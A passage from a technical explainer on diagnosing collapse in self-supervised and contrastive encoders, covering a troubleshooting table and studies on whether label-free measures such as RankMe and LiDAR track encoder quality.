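The table lists the likely causes of each pattern of measurements. The rows about the loss follow directly from its formula. The rows about the spectrum are less certain because different causes can produce the same spectrum, so it is best to make one change at a time and repeat the measurements.

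| Readings | Likely cause | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at $\log(2N-1)$, standard deviation of $z$ near 0, mean cosine near 1 | Complete collapse, perhaps from a high learning rate or training on only the hardest negatives | Restart from a healthy checkpoint with a lower learning rate and all the negatives |
| Loss falls to $-1/\tau$, standard deviation near 0 | The code omits the denominator | Correct the loss |
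| Loss exactly 0 from the first step | No negatives | Check the mask and the batch size |
| Loss starts near the chance level for one processor's images | Each processor uses only its own negatives | Gather all embeddings before computing the loss |
| Loss is "not a number" | Numerical overflow | Use a standard library loss in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Loss stays near chance, standard deviation near $1/\sqrt d$, positives no more similar than other pairs | Wrong pairing, or views with too little in common | Inspect some pairs, then weaken the augmentation |
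| Healthy standard deviation and mean cosine, sudden drop in the spectrum of $z$ but not $h$ | The head discards directions | None if later tasks use only $h$ |
| Sudden drop in the spectra of both $h$ and $z$ | No projection head, strong augmentation or strong weight decay | Add a nonlinear head, or reduce weight decay if there already is one |
| Few directions, but more at each checkpoint | Weak directions learn slowly | Train for longer |
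| High RankMe, much lower LiDAR | Many directions vary between views more than between images | Train for longer, then try weaker augmentation |
| Low loss and broad spectrum, but poor accuracy | Feature suppression | Randomise the easy feature separately in each view |
| Small batch, loss near 0, broad spectrum, accuracy no longer rising | Too few negatives to make the task difficult | Retune the learning rate, then try a larger batch or the decoupled loss |
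| Exactly $M-1$ singular values above zero | Too few images in the measurement | Measure more images |

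## How far can measurements made without labels be trusted?

Measurements made without labels can reliably detect complete and dimensional collapse, but a better score doesn't reliably mean a more useful model. RankMe and LiDAR often identify good settings when all the candidates are runs of one method, but they work less well for comparing different kinds of model. In some recent experiments, encoders lost information they had already learned while the loss and RankMe kept improving.

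### Detecting collapse and ranking healthy models

Embeddings have collapsed, by definition, if their standard deviation is zero or only a few of their singular values are large, so no experiment is needed to show that these measurements detect collapse.

Only experiments can show whether features with a higher RankMe tend to be more useful, since noise can raise it too. Thilak and colleagues also point out that a linear map can change the spectrum arbitrarily. If every direction has some variance, multiplying the outputs by a suitable invertible matrix flattens the spectrum and raises RankMe to its maximum. A linear classifier could undo the multiplication with its own weights, so the outputs are no more informative than before.

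### How RankMe was tested

Garrido and colleagues based RankMe on a limit that applies to every linear classifier. If the embeddings vary along only three directions, the classifier's scores for 1,000 classes also vary along at most three. More directions therefore raise the best training accuracy a linear classifier can reach, until there are more directions than classes. By this argument, a high rank is necessary for good performance but not sufficient.

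RankMe was tested on 110 ResNet-50 models trained with SimCLR and four other methods, using 11 datasets. Within each method, models with a higher RankMe on $z$ generally had higher accuracy on $h$. Exceptions included some poor models whose embeddings had full rank. Among the VICReg models, the one with the highest rank was not the most accurate on StanfordCars, a dataset of car photographs.

RankMe also worked well for choosing settings. When Garrido and colleagues chose SimCLR's temperature by RankMe, a linear classifier on $z$ reached 56.5% on ImageNet, compared with 56.9% when they chose it using labels. The gap was wider after training on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, with 27.1% using RankMe and 28.6% using labels.

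### Where LiDAR did better

Thilak and colleagues compared how RankMe, LiDAR and a linear probe ranked models trained with different settings. Their main score was Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0.5 therefore means that 75% of pairs are in the same order. They also tried computing RankMe on augmented images instead of clean ones. The table includes I-JEPA and data2vec, which also predicts hidden parts of its input:

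| Method | RankMe | RankMe, augmented images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg, after 100 passes | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| I-JEPA, grid of settings | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, random settings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

LiDAR ranked about 91% of pairs of SimCLR models correctly, and RankMe about 75%. The SimCLR model chosen using LiDAR had 58.9% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for the one chosen using RankMe and 59.1% for the best model available. Part of LiDAR's advantage comes from using augmented images, since these also improved RankMe.

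A high correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice of model. In the last row, RankMe on augmented images had the highest correlation, but the model with the best RankMe reached only 53.4%. Choosing by LiDAR gave a model with 61.2% or 66.9%, depending on which of I-JEPA's two encoders supplied the outputs. The best model reached 69.0%.

LiDAR can also fail. With VICReg, it worked well on $h$, but Thilak and colleagues sometimes found that it correlated negatively with accuracy when the embeddings had many dimensions. They compared only models trained with the same method, as Garrido and colleagues recommend for RankMe.

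### A comparison of 260 vision models

In August 2026, Arputharaj and colleagues published a much broader comparison, covering 260 vision models. Of these, 209 were supervised, 32 were self-supervised and 19 were trained both ways. They compared seven label-free measures with the models' accuracy on six datasets of everyday objects, food, flowers, scenes and satellite images.

The table gives the range of Spearman correlations between each measure and the accuracy of a linear classifier. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The number in brackets is how many of the six datasets had a statistically significant correlation.

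| Measure | All 260 models | 32 self-supervised models |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.76 to −0.18 (6) | −0.88 to 0.28 (5) |
| RankMe | 0.09 to 0.46 (5) | −0.18 to 0.62 (2) |
| Stable rank | −0.26 to 0.41 (5) | 0.37 to 0.89 (6) |
| Self-Cluster | −0.30 to 0.09 (3) | −0.91 to −0.25 (5) |

Lower intrinsic dimension was the most consistent predictor of higher accuracy. But it can't replace a test for collapse, because a model whose outputs all lie on one line would also score very low.

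RankMe's correlation with accuracy was mild to moderate across all the models but much stronger within each family of networks, where it was significant in 23 of 24 combinations of family and dataset. But wider networks can reach a higher RankMe and are often more accurate, so width could produce much of this correlation. For RegNet, one of the four families, RankMe's correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 0.90. Dividing RankMe by the width of $h$ changed the correlation to −0.54.

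Predictive strength also depended on the training objective. Self-Cluster, which measures how unevenly the outputs cover the sphere, was a strong predictor for self-supervised models on five datasets but showed no significant correlation for supervised ones. Unlike ordinary supervised training, contrastive training explicitly favours an even spread.

These results show that RankMe is a poor way to choose among downloaded models of different kinds. They don't refute the original case for RankMe, because Arputharaj and colleagues computed it on $h$ instead of $z$ and compared models trained with different methods.

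### A test with known factors

All these studies compare several models to find the best one. Someone monitoring a single run needs to know whether the encoder is still improving. This is hard to test on photographs because nobody has a complete list of what the encoder should have learned. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, avoided this problem by generating images from three known numbers.

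The images are simplified simulations of a particle depositing energy in a detector. Each image is defined by three numbers, two that set the shape of the deposit and one that gives the particle's energy. The simulator places 100 random points in each of four layers according to these numbers. Two views of the same particle share all three numbers and differ only in where the random points fall.

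Kakati trained a small vision transformer on these pairs with LeJEPA, which pulls the embeddings of the two views together and keeps the overall distribution of embeddings close to a standard normal distribution. Balestriero and LeCun introduced the method in *LeJEPA* (2025). They found that its training loss had a Spearman correlation of about 85% with later accuracy across many settings, and proposed using the loss to select models without labels.

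At each checkpoint, Kakati froze the encoder and used 4,000 images to fit a linear regression from $h$ to each of the three numbers. Kakati then measured each regression's $R^2$, the share of the number's variance it predicted, on another 2,000 images. The encoder's readability is the average of the three $R^2$ values. A run counted as declining if its final readability was at least 0.07 below its peak.

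In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose, fell abruptly and never returned to its peak, while the loss kept falling and RankMe rose. Across all 28 runs that declined this way in the checkpoint analysis, median readability was 0.97 at the peak and 0.77 at the end.

Nearly all the declines affected the same combination of the three numbers, and other combinations stayed readable. The loss in that combination was therefore larger than the average fall. When the three numbers are unrelated and on the same scale, their average $R^2$ equals the average over any three perpendicular combinations of them. If one combination accounts for the whole fall, an average fall of 0.21 means that its $R^2$ fell by about 0.63.

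### Alarms and choice of checkpoint

Kakati tracked eleven label-free signals, including the loss, standard deviation, RankMe and LiDAR. After the decline began, eight of them had better values in the declining runs than in comparable runs that didn't decline, though this result depended partly on how the runs were aligned in time.

A signal could still reveal a decline through a sudden change, even in the "good" direction. Kakati therefore applied three standard methods for detecting such changes and counted an alarm as timely if it came within ten passes of the start of a decline:

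| Signal | Timely alarms, out of 26 declines |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 9 |
| LeJEPA's bell-curve penalty | 9 |
| RankMe | 6 |
| Loss | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 4 |
| LiDAR | 3 |

These are the best results for each signal, chosen after the fact, so a monitor set up in advance would probably do worse. The best alarms based on intrinsic dimension also went off in six or seven of the 13 runs that had no decline.

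Loss and RankMe didn't help with choosing a checkpoint either. In all 28 runs, the checkpoints with the lowest loss and the highest RankMe came at or after the start of the decline. Checkpoints chosen by either measure scored a median of 0.21 lower in readability than the best checkpoint, which is no better than always taking the last one.

One version of LiDAR caught most of the declines, but only because of a mistake. LiDAR normally compares groups of views that share everything the training views share, but in the first evaluation the views in each group shared only the energy, and each had a new shape. With two of the detection methods, this version gave timely alarms for 23 to 25 of the 26 declines and at most one false alarm. However, building such groups requires knowing the factors in advance. The score also rose during the decline, so anyone using it to measure quality would have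 chosen the worse checkpoints.

The test was limited to synthetic images from one simulator, small encoders and a reduced version of LeJEPA. The SimCLR model that Kakati tried never moved away from its starting point, even with other learning rates, so the test doesn't show whether contrastive models decline in this way. A different kind of probe might recover some of the lost information, although two nonlinear probes showed the same fall.

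The results are also consistent with the 85% correlation for LeJEPA's loss. That figure comes from comparing runs with different settings, and a loss can rank runs well without reflecting a decline within one of them.

### A similar decline on photographs

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a related problem on natural images in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*. They tested 16 methods on segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, so it needs a good vector for each small patch of the image. As training went on, the loss converged and classification of whole images improved, but segmentation got worse.

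The contrastive method MoCo v3 declined the most. On the PASCAL VOC dataset, its segmentation score fell from 42.0 out of 100 at an earlier checkpoint to 5.9 at the final one. Dai and colleagues attribute this drop to dimensional collapse among the patch vectors.

When computed on whole-image outputs, the usual measures correlated poorly with segmentation performance over the course of training, with an average Kendall's $\tau$ of −0.08 for RankMe and −0.30 for LiDAR. Computing them on patch vectors raised the figures to 0.24 and 0.33, so it helps to measure the vectors that the later task will use. A new score that combines effective rank with the separation of automatically found clusters reached 0.57, but it had almost no correlation with segmentation performance for DINO on three of the four datasets.

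### Why rank can rise while information is lost

RankMe depends on how evenly the outputs vary, not on what the variation represents. Suppose an encoder stores three unrelated factors in separate coordinates, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1, which gives a RankMe of 2.7. Training then replaces the third factor with the square of the first, rescaled to a standard deviation of 3. If the first factor is distributed symmetrically around zero, it is uncorrelated with its square, so the spectrum is now flat. RankMe rises to 3 even though the encoder no longer stores the third factor.

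LiDAR would not detect this either. Both views share the first factor and therefore its square, so the new coordinate distinguishes images consistently. If the views differ by the same small amount of noise in each coordinate, LiDAR rises from 2.4 to 3.

This example shows that such a change is possible, but the cause in Kakati's runs is still unknown. Uncentred RankMe rose there partly because the average output, the largest direction in the spectrum, had a shrinking share during training. But RankMe also rose in 11 of 13 declining runs after centring, which removes the average output.

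The declines stopped when Kakati made the shapes in the two views similar instead of identical. Feature suppression could explain the declines, but here it would have to remove something the encoder had already learned. Instability in the optimiser is another possible explanation.

Rank can also rise as language models get worse. According to *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026), training on duplicated data raised RankMe by 96 to 109, compared with about 2 in healthy training. When the learning rate was too high, centring could change whether RankMe rose or fell. Of the centred and uncentred versions, one fell in all three runs, while the other rose in two.

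### Outputs that are nearly constant within each category

Representations can also have a high rank even when they have collapsed within categories. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* describes a model trained on 57,903 scientific papers, each divided into parts such as a claim, a method and a result. The model had to predict the representation of a hidden part from the paper's other parts.

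The model passed the usual checks. A linear probe predicted each paper's research field with 87.1% accuracy, and the effective rank of the outputs was between 18 and 47 out of 128. But the model's predictions were no better than chance at retrieving a paper's hidden part from among those of all the papers. They scored 0.00 bits, where guessing scores 0 and perfect retrieval scores 14.4. Averaging the input features of the visible parts, with no training, scored 14.3.

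The model had learned which type of part was missing, but almost nothing about which paper the part came from. The type of part accounted for 99.61% of the variance in the model's outputs, and the paper for 0.39%. This solution gives a perfect training loss because the target comes from a slowly changing copy of the same encoder. If both the prediction and the target depend only on the type, they can match exactly.

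The small remainder can explain both healthy readings. A linear probe can amplify small differences between papers, and RankMe gives weak directions considerable weight because it uses the singular values of the outputs instead of their variances. If three directions share 99.61% of the variance equally and the other 125 share 0.39%, RankMe is about 16. Applying the same formula to the variances gives 3.1. The predictions had an effective rank of 1.9, so measuring their rank would have exposed the problem.

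InfoNCE with ordinary negatives from the batch still scored 0 bits in the first experiments. The paper's explanation is that telling the types apart is enough to solve the contrastive task, but this can't be the full reason. In a batch with 100 candidates of each of three types, an output that depends only on type still has a loss of at least $\log 100$, or about 4.6. In later experiments with a different training set-up, InfoNCE scored 14.36 bits, and replacing it with a regression loss reduced the score to 0.31 bits. A contrastive loss can therefore prevent this collapse, but other training choices affect whether it does.

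All the evidence comes from one collection of papers, and the retrieval task is so easy that a standard keyword search scores 14.3 bits. A model that succeeds at this task can identify a paper but may not have learned anything about scientific reasoning.

### Checks that use labels or known factors

The most direct safeguard is to run a probe at every saved checkpoint and compare its result with the best earlier one. A few thousand labelled images may be enough. The labels should match the intended use, because a classifier for whole images can improve while segmentation gets worse. Probing takes more compute than a label-free measure. In the experiments of Dai and colleagues, selecting a checkpoint with labels took 2.43 GPU-hours, about 100 times as long as using their label-free score. It improved segmentation by 3.6 points, compared with 3.0 for the label-free score. Selecting by the loss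 made segmentation 1.0 point worse.

When labels are scarce, known factors can partly replace them. Researchers can generate simple images, or add a digit of known identity and position to real ones, and test whether a probe can read those factors from $h$. Testing combinations of factors as well as each one separately is useful. Kakati did this by comparing the regression errors at two checkpoints to find the combination whose error had grown most. A factor added to the training images can become an easy feature that suppresses others, so it is safer to add it only to the test images. The probe then tests whether $h$ can represent the added factor, which gives weaker evidence about the features of the original photographs.

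Searching for an image's second view among other images of the same class can reveal collapse within categories. If the encoder separates dogs from boats but gives all dogs nearly the same vector, the search will fail even though classification works. Running the same search with raw input features or an untrained encoder shows how difficult the task is. Whether a failure matters depends on the application, since a classifier of dogs and boats doesn't need to tell one dog from another.
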